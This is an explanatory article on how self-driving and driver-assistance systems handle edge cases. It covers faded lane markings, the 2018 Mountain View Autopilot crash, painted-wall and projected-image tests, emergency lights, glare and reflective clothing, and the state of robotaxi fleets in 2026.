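# How well self-driving vehicles handle edge cases, and why reliability improves slowly

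## What is an edge case for a self-driving car?

In a self-driving car, software does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. In 1994 the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns installed cameras and a computer in two Mercedes sedans, and a year later his team's system could drive itself for 95% of a 1,600-kilometre trip on public roads, as Miller recounts in *Seeing Like a Sedan*. The cameras recorded only in black and white, so the software missed the yellow lines that road crews paint over white ones in construction zones.

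Companies now carry paying passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel, and the software rarely has trouble in ordinary traffic. A writer for the industry publication Understanding Robots took five rides in San Francisco in 2026 in robotaxis (self-driving taxis) from Waymo, Zoox and Tesla, and noticed one minor mistake. The writer warned against reading much into this, since human drivers go tens of thousands of miles between serious crashes and even a hundred faultless rides would be weak evidence of safety. Many of the remaining failures happen in unusual situations, such as a closed lane, a flooded street or a road worker holding a sign. The industry calls these "edge cases", though people in it disagree about what the term covers.

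### From sensors to steering

Suppose a car is moving along a city street at 50 kilometres per hour, or about 14 metres per second. A delivery van has stopped ahead, and a pedestrian stands beside it, half hidden. The car's sensors record pixels, radio echoes and laser reflections. Perception, the first part of the system to process this data, turns it into something like a list of objects, lanes and distances, which here includes a stationary van 30 metres ahead, a person at its rear corner, a lane line and a green light. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. The van will probably stay where it is, but the person may step out. Planning chooses the car's path and speed, perhaps slowing down and moving half a metre to the left, and control turns that choice into a steering angle and a brake pressure.

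The car repeats this cycle many times a second, and an error in an early step carries through to the later ones. If the perception system classifies the pedestrian as part of the van, the prediction system does not estimate the pedestrian's movement, and the planning system does not slow the car for them.

Cameras supply colour, text and fine detail. Traffic lights, signs and lane paint are designed for human eyes, so a camera picks up most of what they convey. But software has to estimate distance by comparing images from different angles or successive moments, and darkness and low sun degrade the picture. Radar uses reflected radio waves to measure distance and speed, even in fog, but at a coarser resolution. Lidar builds a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings by timing reflected laser pulses. It works at night, although rain, snow and fog can block the pulses. According to Miller,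 lidar and radar have an advantage in unusual situations because both register a solid object whatever it looks like and however rarely it appeared in training. They are less useful for working out what an object means. Lidar can detect a flat panel on a pole at the roadside, but the car still has to work out whether the panel is a stop sign.

A detailed map adds information that engineers recorded before the trip, such as the course of each lane and the position of signs and lights. The software can compare live data with this map. But roads change, and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued in 2019 that a car that depends on such a map will fail when its surroundings no longer match it.

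Waymo combines cameras, radar, lidar and maps, while Tesla relies on cameras, eight in its current design. The companies also organise their software differently. Tesla uses an end-to-end system, a single neural network that turns sensor data into driving commands. Waymo trains its networks together but keeps perception and planning distinct, so its engineers can find out which of the two caused an error. Miller says that with an end-to-end system, nobody can be certain whether the car braked for the red light, a pedestrian or a missing manhole cover, and that correcting one fault means retraining the whole network. He may overstate how opaque such a network is, since engineers can alter its input and watch what changes, but faults are still easier to trace in a system like Waymo's.

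### Supervised and driverless systems

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere, in all conditions). Most of the current evidence concerns Levels 2 and 4. At Level 2, a supervised system steers and brakes while a human driver must watch the road and stay ready to take over. Tesla sells car owners a Level 2 system called Full Self-Driving, and added "(Supervised)" to the name in 2024. At Level 4, a driverless system does all the driving within set limits, and no human in the vehicle is responsible for it.

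When a supervised system meets something it cannot handle, the person behind the wheel is supposed to catch the error. A driverless system has to cope by itself or with remote assistance, which is help from a human over a data link. A good record with a driver on board is therefore poor evidence of how the same software would perform without one. Tesla runs both kinds of taxi. In California they have had safety drivers, as the state's regulators required, while in Texas some run without a human supervisor on board.

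The "set limits" in the definition of Level 4 are the roads, speeds, weather and hours in which a company designs the system to drive. They are also called its operating limits, or operational design domain, and they can be very tight. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has offered newcomers in San Francisco rides that start in front of one storefront and end at one of about a dozen destinations that the company chose. Waymo, by contrast, serves the city as a general taxi. Regulators can also narrow the limits. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars had entered active construction zones, and the company then suspended freeway rides throughout the United States but continued to serve city streets, as Dnistran reported in *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*.

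Tight operating limits remove whole categories of difficult situations, such as those found only on freeways, but a water main can still burst on a city street where the cars drive. The limits also reduce how much a safety record proves, because good driving on a few selected routes may not carry over to the rest of a city.

### Gaps in the training data

In most engineering, an edge case is a problem that appears at some extreme, such as a maximum load. In the self-driving industry, the term has come to mean a rare or unusual situation, and it is often used as an excuse after an embarrassing incident. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, more usefully defines an edge case as something the training data lacks or under-represents, however common it is on the road. Rain is an edge case for a car trained only in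 sunshine, and so is a high-visibility vest for a car whose developers kept it away from construction zones. Koopman's own team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor roadworks.

Training data can be pictured as dots on a sheet of paper, with driving on dry days in one cluster and driving on wet days in another. (A real system works with far more than two dimensions.) A road that is still damp an hour after the rain has stopped falls in the gap between the clusters. The system has few examples of such roads and may treat this one as fully dry or fully wet more or less arbitrarily, although the right speed is somewhere between the two. A frozen or flooded road lies far from both clusters, so the system has nothing to extrapolate from and its response is close to a guess.

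More of the right data would help with wet and icy roads. Koopman considers new combinations of familiar things a harder kind of edge case. His example combines a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign, all of which appear many times in any good training set.

If a person is resting a hand on a stop sign fixed in the ground, a self-driving car should stop, let the person cross if they intend to, and then drive on. If the person is a road worker holding the sign's pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". The car's perception system might correctly label the person, pole and stop sign in both scenes, even though the car should behave differently in each. A car that mistakes the worker's sign for a fixed one will stop, wait a moment and set off, possibly into a lane that the worker has just given to oncoming traffic. A car that makes the opposite mistake will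 stay stopped at an ordinary junction for no reason.

Several clues could separate the scenes, but each can fail. The worker is probably wearing high-visibility clothing, but a passing cyclist may be too. The construction zone may be out of sight around a corner. The foot of the pole may rest on the road surface or beside it. A permanent sign usually has a typical post in a typical place. A detailed map might list the permanent signs, if the car has one that is current. Even as yes-or-no questions, these five clues give 32 combinations, and only a few will be common in any dataset. Similar problems arise near schools, where a crossing guard may hold a stop paddle out or let it hang, and a pupil may wear a T-shirt with a stop sign printed on it.

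Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, draws the same distinction between odd objects and odd situations. He told Tech Brew that general-purpose vision software copes fairly well with a strange sight such as a pedestrian carrying a disco ball. He finds cases that depend on human behaviour harder, because they require reasoning about what people are doing.

Koopman stretches his definition a little too far when he writes that any mistake by the car shows it had met an edge case, unless some equipment was defective. That makes "edge case" nearly another word for "error", and outsiders seldom have access to the training data that would confirm that a mistake involved an edge case. The claim also fits badly with systems that fail despite having had plenty of examples, a possibility Koopman himself raises when he notes that retraining does not always work. Tech Brew,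 by contrast, excludes the trouble Waymo's cars have had around school buses because school buses are common. Koopman's view is better here, because a common situation can be badly covered in the data, and calling the failure ordinary doesn't help the passenger.

### Why rare does not mean harmless

The expected harm from a situation depends on how often it arises and how bad the result is when the car handles it wrongly. Koopman compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. Someone who studied a million Powerball tickets would probably find no prize of a million dollars or more, and might conclude that such prizes do not exist. Severe crashes are similarly rare per mile, so even a large, unbiased collection of driving data can lack the events that matter most. One of his examples is a dry road made slippery by spilled oil, which happens in the real world but is too uncommon to have turned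 up in the data.

There are also many different edge cases. Statisticians use the term long tail, or heavy tail, when a very large number of situations are each rare but together carry a risk too large to ignore. If there were ten thousand different hazards and a car met each one only once in a hundred million miles, it would still meet one of them every ten thousand miles on average.

A growing fleet encounters rare situations even sooner. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites regulatory data showing about 1.53 million driverless Waymo rides in California in September 2026. At that volume, a situation that arises once in a million rides occurs once or twice a month in California alone. Most of these encounters will end without injury, but Koopman still counts them as safety problems when the result could have been severe, because the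 same luck can't be relied on with a larger fleet.

Koopman and Olson both think it is hopeless to try to collect every case in advance. Most miles bring nothing new. Laura Major, who runs the robotaxi company Motional, said in January 2026 that less than 1% of the data from its fleet is helpful. Olson hopes that software will learn to reason about unfamiliar scenes as a newly licensed sixteen-year-old can, and so need far fewer examples. He is selling vehicles based on that hope, and the comparison with a teenager is an analogy, not a test result. Koopman thinks machine learning has no common sense and imitates it unevenly.

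A system can still be robust without having encountered everything before. "Robust" here means that it either handles a situation safely or detects that it cannot and brings the vehicle to a safe state. Miller describes a Waymo taxi that behaved robustly in dense San Francisco fog by finding a place to pull over and suspending the trip, although the passenger did not arrive. The Zoox vehicle that made the one mistake in those five rides also behaved robustly, though less elegantly. It drove up to a portable sign blocking its lane, reversed about 100 feet on an empty stretch of road and went around. Detection is the difficult part because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in situations for which they have little training. A car that does not detect its uncertainty will neither pull over nor request help. Stopping can also be unsafe, for instance in a live traffic lane or on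 a railway crossing.

### Who drives without a human at the end of 2026

Waymo runs the largest driverless service in the United States. It had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It was reportedly aiming for 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). The company operates in 15 American cities and says its cars had covered more than 270 million driverless miles by July.

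Tesla started fully driverless operation in Austin in January 2026 with a handful of cars. On 27 November it had 1,841 vehicles on the Texas register of automated vehicles, according to Tesla Mag's *285 Cybercab en un jour*. Of these, 1,107 were Cybercabs, two-seaters without a steering wheel or pedals, and 734 were Model Y cars. Registration only permits a vehicle to operate, and the number that carry passengers may be much lower. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) noted that in mid-November the public could ride in a Cybercab only in Austin. Waymo had 1,321 vehicles on the same register at that time, so Tesla had more registered vehicles in Texas but may not have had more carrying passengers.

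Zoox has about 100 purpose-built vehicles nationwide. Its commercial service in Las Vegas runs between fixed points such as hotels and the airport. Aurora uses driverless technology in heavy trucks that haul freight between cities.

Baidu's Apollo Go is the largest robotaxi operator in China and competes with Pony.ai and WeRide, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. Apollo Go covered 30 cities in October 2026, according to Huxiu's *小马智行* (2026), a Chinese business article about Pony.ai. Pony.ai's quarterly results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), report a fleet of 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September and a target of 3,500 by the end of the year. WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles in 13 countries at the end of July, though that total may include its driverless buses and street sweepers.

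## Why do worn lane markings and painted roads mislead a car?

A car's camera usually finds the lane by its paint, which is difficult where the paint has worn away. A camera system can also mistake a picture of a road for a real one. In both cases the camera may record the scene accurately, and the error arises when software infers from patches of light and dark what lies ahead and how far away it is.

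### How a camera finds a lane

Lane paint stands out because it is brighter than the road around it. Early lane-finding software looked for the jump from dark asphalt to a narrow bright stripe and back. Newer systems use a neural network, trained on many labelled pictures of roads, that gives each line a position and a confidence score. The network handles shadows and dirt better, but it still needs some contrast between paint and road.

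A line also shrinks quickly with distance. If a stripe 10 centimetres wide spans ten pixels at 10 metres, it spans only two at 50 metres. Where the paint has worn, those two pixels may be hardly brighter than the pixels around them.

The software then joins the pieces of paint into a lane by fitting a smooth curve through them. A simple version gives the sideways position *x* of a line at a distance *z* ahead of the car:

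*x* = *a* + *bz* + ½*cz*²

Here *a* is how far the line is to one side of the car now, *b* is the angle between the car and the lane, and *c* is the curvature of the road. Nearby paint is enough to estimate *a*, but estimating *c* depends mostly on distant paint, which covers the fewest pixels in the camera image. On a bend with a radius of 500 metres, *c* is 0.002 per metre and the line shifts 2.5 metres sideways over the next 50. If the software gets *c* wrong by a fifth, its estimate of the lane is half a metre off at that distance. The fitted curve does help by bridging the gaps in a dashed or patchy line.

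If one lane line disappears, the software can estimate its position from the other line by assuming a normal lane width. It can also use the edge of the road, follow the vehicle ahead or, in some cars, consult a stored map. All of these can mislead it. The road edge moves away from the lane at an exit, the vehicle ahead may be leaving the highway, and the map may be out of date.

Manufacturers' lane-keeping systems behave differently where lanes merge or the road divides. *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Hyundai Ioniq 5 that detected the lines clearly where two lanes merged but still drifted 0.4 metres to the left, after which its lane keeping switched off. A Ford Mach-E stayed in the middle of its lane where the road divided, and the researchers suspect that Ford's software follows whichever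 line continues unchanged.

Worn paint mainly lowers the software's confidence, and a system that loses the lane can at least warn the driver. Doubled paint can be worse. After roadworks, an old line may remain visible beside the new one, and if both have good contrast, the software can follow the wrong line with high confidence, as happened with Dickmanns's black-and-white cameras in the 1990s. Nothing then triggers a warning. On a wet road, a film of water reflects the sky or oncoming headlights, so the asphalt can look as bright as the paint. Spray and snow hide the lines altogether.

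### The Mountain View crash

On the morning of 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X was driving south on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California. The driver had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's basic supervised system, which was controlling the speed and steering. The car was approaching an exit on the left, where a long triangle of pavement, called a gore, separates the exit lane from the highway. Two white lines mark the gore's sides, and a concrete barrier stands at its wide end. The gore had no stripes inside it at the time.

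*Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, reconstructs the last ten seconds before the crash from the car's stored data. The Tesla was following another car at about 65 mph. At 5.9 seconds and 560 feet from the barrier, the lane-keeping software turned the steering wheel 5.6 degrees to the left, towards the gore. Two seconds later the Tesla was in the middle of the gore and no longer detected the car it had been following, which had stayed on the highway. It therefore began to accelerate towards the 75 mph cruising speed the driver had set. It hit the crash attenuator, a crushable cushion in front of the barrier, at about 71 mph. Autopilot gave no warning and the automatic emergency brake did not operate. The driver neither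 braked nor steered, and he died in hospital that afternoon.

The line between the driver's lane and the gore had faded along the first half of the gore, and the line on the far side was more prominent. Tesla's engineers told the investigators that the software had probably lost its lane prediction for a moment, identified a stronger line on the far side, or both. If the software treated the far line as the edge of the car's lane, it would have placed the centre of the lane further left, partly inside the gore.

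This explanation is plausible, but the NTSB could not establish the exact reason. The sun was also shining towards the camera from slightly left of centre, but investigators who drove the route a few days later found only minor glare and could make out the lines. The Almanac, a local newspaper, reported that video which might have helped was unavailable because the crash had badly damaged the car's computer.

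Some evidence suggests that the error was repeatable. Investigators found two similar swerves in the car's log, on 27 February and 19 March, apparently at the same place. Both times the driver steered back within two seconds. After the second, he texted a friend that Autopilot had "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". On the day of the crash he did not correct the car in time, and a game was open on his phone. The NTSB listed distraction and overreliance on Autopilot as part of the probable cause, along with the system's limitations.

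The road's crash attenuator was also still damaged. A Toyota Prius had crushed it at more than 75 mph eleven days before the Tesla crash, and the Prius driver survived. The NTSB concluded that the Tesla driver would most likely have lived if the attenuator had been repaired. Vehicles had damaged it at least 12 times since 2006, so the exit probably confused human drivers as well.

Tesla's on-screen instructions told drivers not to use the lane-keeping feature where markings were "absent, faded, or ambiguous". But drivers could switch it on wherever it detected markings, and they had to notice at highway speed when the paint became too faint. Tesla had also begun sending out a software update meant to improve recognition of poor and faded markings, according to GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*. Thirteen attempts to install it in this car failed because of a weak wireless connection. The NTSB did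 not know whether the update would have prevented the crash.

### How well do newer cars read poor markings?

Lane keeping assist, which steers a car back towards its lane or keeps it centred there, has since become standard equipment. In the United States, 86.3% of 2023 model-year vehicles had it, up from 1.4% in 2015. Researchers can now study many models on public roads, and their measurements confirm that poor markings cause problems, although the size of the effect is less clear.

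Wang and colleagues used the OpenLKA dataset, which contains more than 200 hours of driving in Florida, recorded from the summer of 2024 onwards, and over 80 hours from volunteers in various countries. The dataset covers more than 60 car models. The researchers matched the cars' internal data to video. They estimated each car's position in its lane using openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system with its own camera software.

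On fairly straight roads with clear lines, the cars stayed within about 0.2 metres of the lane centre. The team treated a deviation of more than 0.25 metres as an anomaly, and one of more than 0.65 metres, or any case in which lane keeping switched off, as a critical failure. Faded markings, low contrast and sharp curves were the most common conditions in the failures, and combinations of them often led to larger deviations. In one case, a car on pale pavement with white lines drifted 0.4 metres right and then 0.8 metres left as a large truck passed on that side, and the driver had to take over.

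A car may also fail to follow a sharp curve that its camera has detected correctly, because the system is limited in how hard and how quickly it can turn the wheel. An Ioniq 5 ended up 1.2 metres off centre on one such curve.

The study collected failures and then examined the conditions in which they happened, which is a good way to find causes but does not show how often cars fail per mile of road with faded paint. Openpilot also uses a camera to find the same faint lines when it estimates how far the car has strayed, so the estimate is probably least accurate where the paint is worst.

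*Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) examines whether cars alert their drivers when lane lines are hard to detect. It uses the difficult-driving part of the earlier study's dataset, so it is not an independent check on that study. The data cover 39,800 seconds, or about 11 hours, in 13 Toyota, Lexus, Hyundai and Honda models. A separate windscreen camera running openpilot's vision model recorded the model's confidence about the lane lines.

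Its confidence was low in 8% of the seconds with clear markings, 13% with faded ones, 18% with low contrast and 24% where something covered the paint. Some of this variation may come from other differences between the roads, such as speed and traffic. After the researchers adjusted for those, the odds of low confidence were 1.31 times as high on faded markings as on clear ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 to 2.19. An effect of that size would matter, but the interval includes 1, so the data are also consistent with no effect.

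The dashboards were less consistent. Hyundai's and Honda's showed "not detected" more often on faded markings than on clear ones, as they should, but Toyota's showed it less often.

| Make | "Not detected" on clear markings | "Not detected" on faded markings | Estimated share of hard-to-read seconds reported | Low-confidence episodes with no report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota and Lexus | 31% | 21% | 46% | 50% |
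| Hyundai | 14% | 23% | 44% | 54% |
| Honda (one model) | 5% | 9% | 79% | 10% |

Nobody has a reliable record of whether the markings were readable in each second, so the fourth column of the table comes from a statistical model. The model estimates readability from the pattern of agreement among three fallible signals: the dashboard status, openpilot's confidence and any forceful steering by the driver. Across all makes, the dashboards reported 47% of the seconds that the model classified as having hard-to-read lines. But the model's estimates closely follow openpilot's confidence, so the 47% largely compares the dashboards with another camera system that can also be wrong.

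The silent failures coincided with worse driving. When the dashboard showed a detected lane but openpilot's confidence was low, and the driver was not actively steering, the car's sideways position varied about 60% more over the next three seconds than when both systems detected the lane. The driver was steering in 78% of the silent seconds, which reduces the danger. Autopilot also gave no warning as the car entered the gore in Mountain View, and it seems drivers of ordinary cars still can't count on one.

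Better paint would help. Wang and colleagues recommend reflective, high-contrast markings and more regular maintenance, especially on rural roads. Road authorities first need to know where the bad paint is. *Deep Learning-Based Road Lane Quality Assessment from Egocentric Dashcam Video* (2026) describes a cheap way to score the contrast and continuity of markings in smartphone video. The study had no human ratings to check the scores against, so it is not yet clear how well the scores predict where a car will lose its lane.

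### Why can a picture pass for a road?

A single camera image does not determine how far away an object is. A lorry 2.5 metres wide and 25 metres away fills the same part of the image as a one-metre-wide poster of that lorry 10 metres away. The camera records the direction light comes from, and light from the poster can come from exactly the same directions as light from the lorry.

Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Dash2Sim* when they tried to turn dashcam videos into three-dimensional scenes. The recovered shapes had no fixed scale, and driving straight ahead changed the viewpoint too little to estimate depth well. They had to add Google Street View pictures, taken from known positions, to work out how large everything was.

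A driving system has more information than a dashcam clip contains, including the car's speed and the height of its camera. It can also use the assumption that other vehicles stand on the ground and are of normal size, and a neural network can learn many such regularities without anyone programming them. But a good painting of a road reproduces the same visual cues. The painted lines converge towards a painted horizon, and the painted cars get smaller in the right proportion.

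A moving car should be able to distinguish a road painted on a wall from a real one by how the image changes. An object's width in the image is proportional to 1/*Z*, where *Z* is its distance, so it grows at a relative rate of *v*/*Z* as a car approaches at speed *v*. At 20 metres per second (45 mph), a wall 40 metres ahead initially grows at a rate of 50% a second, while a real scene 400 metres ahead grows at 5%. After one second, the wall is 20 metres away and looks twice as big, but the real scene has hardly changed. The wall also grows as a whole, whereas on a real road the nearby surface moves quickly towards the car while the horizon stays almost still.

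These differences are large over a second but small between two video frames. At 30 frames a second, a detail 100 pixels from the point the car is heading towards moves outwards by about 1.7 pixels per frame if it is on the wall, and by about 0.2 pixels if it belongs to the distant scene. A detail only 10 pixels from that point moves a tenth as far. So the software has the least motion to measure straight ahead, where the car is about to drive. It can compare more frames, but that takes time. Miller recounts that Dickmanns's early system also needed several frames to judge the distance of a car that had cut in. A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs about 29 metres to stop if its brakes can slow it by 7 metres per second every second. At 40 metres from the wall, it therefore has little more than half a second to start braking.

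To detect a painted wall, the network must also have learned to use the way the image grows as the car approaches. In ordinary training data, almost everything that looks like an open road is one, so a network can do well without learning this. A painted wall is an edge case in Koopman's sense. Lidar avoids the problem because it measures the distance to the surface directly.

### The painted-wall test

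In March 2025, Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer who makes popular science videos, set up a foam wall across a road with a picture of the road ahead on it, like the false tunnels in the Road Runner cartoons. He tested a Tesla Model Y with Autopilot on and a Lexus RX fitted with lidar (Rivard, 2025, *Tesla’s Autopilot Fooled by Wile E. Coyote, Engineer Mark Rober*). The Lexus stopped, but the Tesla drove through the wall, at 40 mph according to 98.7 The River's *SELF-DRIVING TESLA CRASHES INTO WALL PAINTED TO LOOK LIKE A ROAD* (2025). Over six tests, which included a child-sized dummy in artificial fog and rain, the Tesla passed three and the Lexus passed all six.

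Tesla owners soon noticed that Autopilot had switched itself off just before the impact. Rober released the raw footage and said, in a statement quoted by Sportskeeda, that this happened 17 frames before the car hit the wall. He said he didn't know why and that his feet hadn't touched the pedals. If the video ran at 30 frames a second, the car was about 10 metres from the wall when Autopilot switched off, less than half the distance it needed to stop. Autopilot should have braked well before that, so the late switch-off hardly excuses its failure to do so.

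A better objection is that Rober tested Autopilot, the basic system, and not Full Self-Driving, which Tesla had developed much further. A writer on the blog Brad Ideas argued that nobody should expect a driver-assistance feature to handle such a wall and that the test should have covered the current state of the art. But ZME Science argued that Full Self-Driving uses the same camera-based approach and might have done no better. A commenter on the blog added that many older Teslas are still on the road, whatever the newest software can do. The video is fair evidence about the cars that run Autopilot, but weak evidence against camera-only driving in general.

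A Tesla owner, Kyle Paul, soon repeated the wall test with Full Self-Driving. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v13 passes the ‘painted wall test’ while FSD v12 fails* (2025) reports that version 12 failed, while a Cybertruck with version 13 stopped just in front of the wall. Tesla Oracle is an enthusiasts' site, and nobody independent supervised the test. Version 13 also ran only on Teslas with the company's newer computer and cameras, so the hardware may explain part of the improvement. Still, the result is evidence that a camera system can detect such a wall. Some combination of software and hardware apparently used the cue in the moving image, or perhaps detected the edges of the wall or a mismatch in the lighting.

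One successful stop is weak evidence that a system is reliable. If every run has the same chance of failure, it takes 59 successful runs in a row to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. A single collision shows that failure is possible. Neither result measures how often a car will meet a painted wall, which presumably almost never happens on public roads. The OECD, which keeps a register of harm from AI, made a similar distinction in *Tesla Autopilot Vulnerability Exposed in Demonstration Tests* (2025). It classed the test as a hazard, meaning a malfunction that could plausibly lead to harm, because only the wall was damaged.

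The test is a sign of a wider weakness. In Mountain View, the Tesla accelerated towards a barrier that nobody had disguised. The NTSB found that the car's emergency braking, like most manufacturers' at the time, was built and tested mainly to detect other vehicles. Official US tests used only vehicle-shaped targets, at speeds up to 45 mph. Solid objects that the software has not learned to recognise can be as dangerous as a wall that looks like a road, and they are far more common.

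### Projected and printed images

A camera system can also make the opposite mistake and react to an object that exists only as an image. Ben Nassi and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University demonstrated this in *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020). A Tesla Model X running Autopilot mistook a figure projected onto the road for a pedestrian and slowed down. It also stopped for a stop sign that appeared for a fraction of a second in an advertisement on a roadside screen. A human driver might not have noticed the sign and would have had little reason to obey it.

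The team's proposed remedy uses only the camera. Four small neural networks assess an apparent object's brightness, surroundings, surface and depth, and a fifth combines their outputs. A projected pedestrian, for instance, may have the texture of the asphalt behind it. The method separated phantoms from real objects almost perfectly on the team's own test images. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many real pedestrians the method would reject over millions of miles, and ignoring a real pedestrian would be much worse than sometimes braking for an image.

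In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Ningfei Wang and colleagues (2025) tested published methods of faking or disguising traffic signs on commercial vehicles. Some methods worked every time against a particular function in a particular car, but overall they succeeded much less often than earlier academic papers had suggested. One reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory after detecting it, so disguising the sign for only part of the car's approach has little effect. This memory could also make a briefly detected false sign more troublesome, because the car may keep treating it as real after it disappears.

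## Why do unusual lights, glare and fog hide other vehicles?

At night, a camera may record little of the vehicle ahead except two red lamps. Software can calculate the vehicle's distance from the gap between the lamps in the image, but only if it has a good estimate of the actual gap. Flashing lights, low sun, fog and dust change or weaken the contrast between a vehicle and its background, sometimes so much that the vehicle no longer shows up in the image. Radar and lidar would help in some of these conditions, but companies disagree about whether a self-driving car needs them.

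### Two red lamps in the dark

The angle between two lamps from the camera's position, in radians, is roughly their spacing divided by their distance. Lamps 1.5 metres apart on a car 150 metres ahead and lamps 0.3 metres apart on a motorcycle 30 metres ahead both appear 0.01 radians apart, a little over half a degree. Software that mistakes the motorcycle's lamps for a car's will place the motorcycle at 150 metres instead of 30.

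In daylight, the shape of the rider and the road between the two vehicles would correct the mistake. Fewer cues remain in the dark, but one is how quickly the image grows as the car approaches. If the car is closing on the motorcycle at 10 metres per second, the gap between the lamps grows by 33% a second, compared with under 7% for a real car 150 metres away. The software can calculate the time to collision, here three seconds, by dividing one by the growth rate, without knowing the lamps' actual spacing. But the change in each frame is small. On a camera with 1,280 pixels across a 50-degree view, the lamps are about 15 pixels apart, and at 30 frames a second the gap grows by about a sixth of a pixel per frame.

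A lamp's height in the image is another cue to its distance. From a camera 1.4 metres above the road, a motorcycle lamp at a height of 0.7 metres appears 1.3 degrees below the horizon at 30 metres, while the lamps of the distant car are only about 0.2 degrees below it. This difference is useful on a flat road, but a gentle slope, or the nose of the self-driving car dipping as it brakes, can shift the image by about as much.

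Confusion of this kind became a popular explanation for two fatal crashes in July 2022, when Teslas hit motorcycles from behind in the dark in Riverside, California, and near Salt Lake City, Utah. The Utah driver told police that Autopilot was on and that he had not seen the motorcycle. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator that can order vehicle recalls, investigated both crashes. No investigator appears to have publicly confirmed the lamp-spacing explanation. To do so, they would have to recover the distance the software assigned to the lamps in the last seconds and show that it was too large. The geometry makes the explanation plausible, but the software may also have missed the lamps, or detected the motorcycle and failed to brake.

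Automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars also has room to improve. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, revised its test of these systems to include motorcycles, large trucks and higher speeds. Of the first ten small SUVs that IIHS (2024) tested this way, only the Subaru Forester earned a good rating. The rating reflects all three changes, so it doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from motorcycles.

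### Do flashing lights blind the software?

In August 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation into Teslas that had hit stopped emergency vehicles while Autopilot was on. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that the investigation covered about 765,000 cars and began with 11 crashes, at scenes marked by warning lights, flares or cones. Such scenes are hard for a human driver to miss, but they present a driving system with several difficulties at once, including a stationary vehicle in a travel lane, an unfamiliar road layout and, often, darkness.

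*PaniCar* (2025), a study by researchers at Ben-Gurion University, examined whether flashing emergency lights could be part of the cause. The researchers collected footage from seven commercial driver-assistance products: a Tesla Model 3, a car from an unnamed manufacturer and five simpler systems from brands such as HP and Rexing. They ran four object detectors on the footage. Such a detector draws a box around each object and gives it a confidence score between 0 and 1. In images from the Tesla's front camera, one detector gave a vehicle a score of 0.98 with its emergency lights off and 0.03 with them on.

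The detectors' score rose and fell with the intensity of the light, so they lost the vehicle in some frames and found it again in others. Driving software usually tracks objects over time and can keep track of one through a short gap in detection. But if a lamp flashes twice a second and stays lit for half of each cycle, each flash lasts a quarter of a second, or seven to eight frames at 30 frames a second. Software that drops an object after five missed frames would lose the vehicle at every flash and have to start tracking it again. During each flash, a car travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) covers 7.5 metres.

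The experiment shows that flashing lights can disrupt detection in images from a real car's camera. It does not show that they disrupted Autopilot, because the team tested detectors it had chosen, not Tesla's software. Most of the cars in the first 11 crashes probably also had radar, which Tesla began removing only in May 2021, and flashing lights do not affect radar. But basic automotive radar constantly picks up echoes from bridges, signs and parked cars. To prevent needless braking, manufacturers have commonly programmed cruise control to ignore most stationary objects, which can include a stopped fire engine.

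NHTSA's investigation came to focus on drivers. It had covered more than 900 crashes, at least 13 of them fatal, when it closed in 2024, according to IoT World Today's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla Crashes in Low Visibility Conditions*. In December 2023 Tesla had recalled 2,031,220 cars because Autopilot's controls did not do enough to prevent misuse. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but issued a software update that made the visual alerts more prominent and let the car suspend Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, for drivers who repeatedly stopped paying attention. After cars with the update crashed, NHTSA opened another inquiry in April 2024 into whether the update was adequate. The remedy made sense because an attentive driver would avoid most collisions with a parked police car, but it did not address why the software so often failed to stop by itself.

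Such crashes have continued. Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove past cones and flares through a closure on Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. According to Digital Trends, investigators had not confirmed that the system was active. The car's data logs should eventually show whether it was.

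### Clothes that shine too well

Reflective strips on clothing send a headlight's beam back towards the car, so they look very bright to the driver. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (January 2025) describes tests in which the strips made the wearer harder for some automatic braking systems to detect.

The institute drove a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester at 25 mph towards a dummy crossing the track at a right angle. The dummy wore black, white or reflective clothing. The researchers ran the tests with no road lighting, with 10 lux on the crossing and with 20 lux, the level the federal government recommends. Zino reports in *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* that the Honda hit the dummy in 84% of the runs and the Mazda in 88%. Neither car slowed at all when reflective strips marked the dummy's limbs, which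 helps human drivers recognise a walking person.

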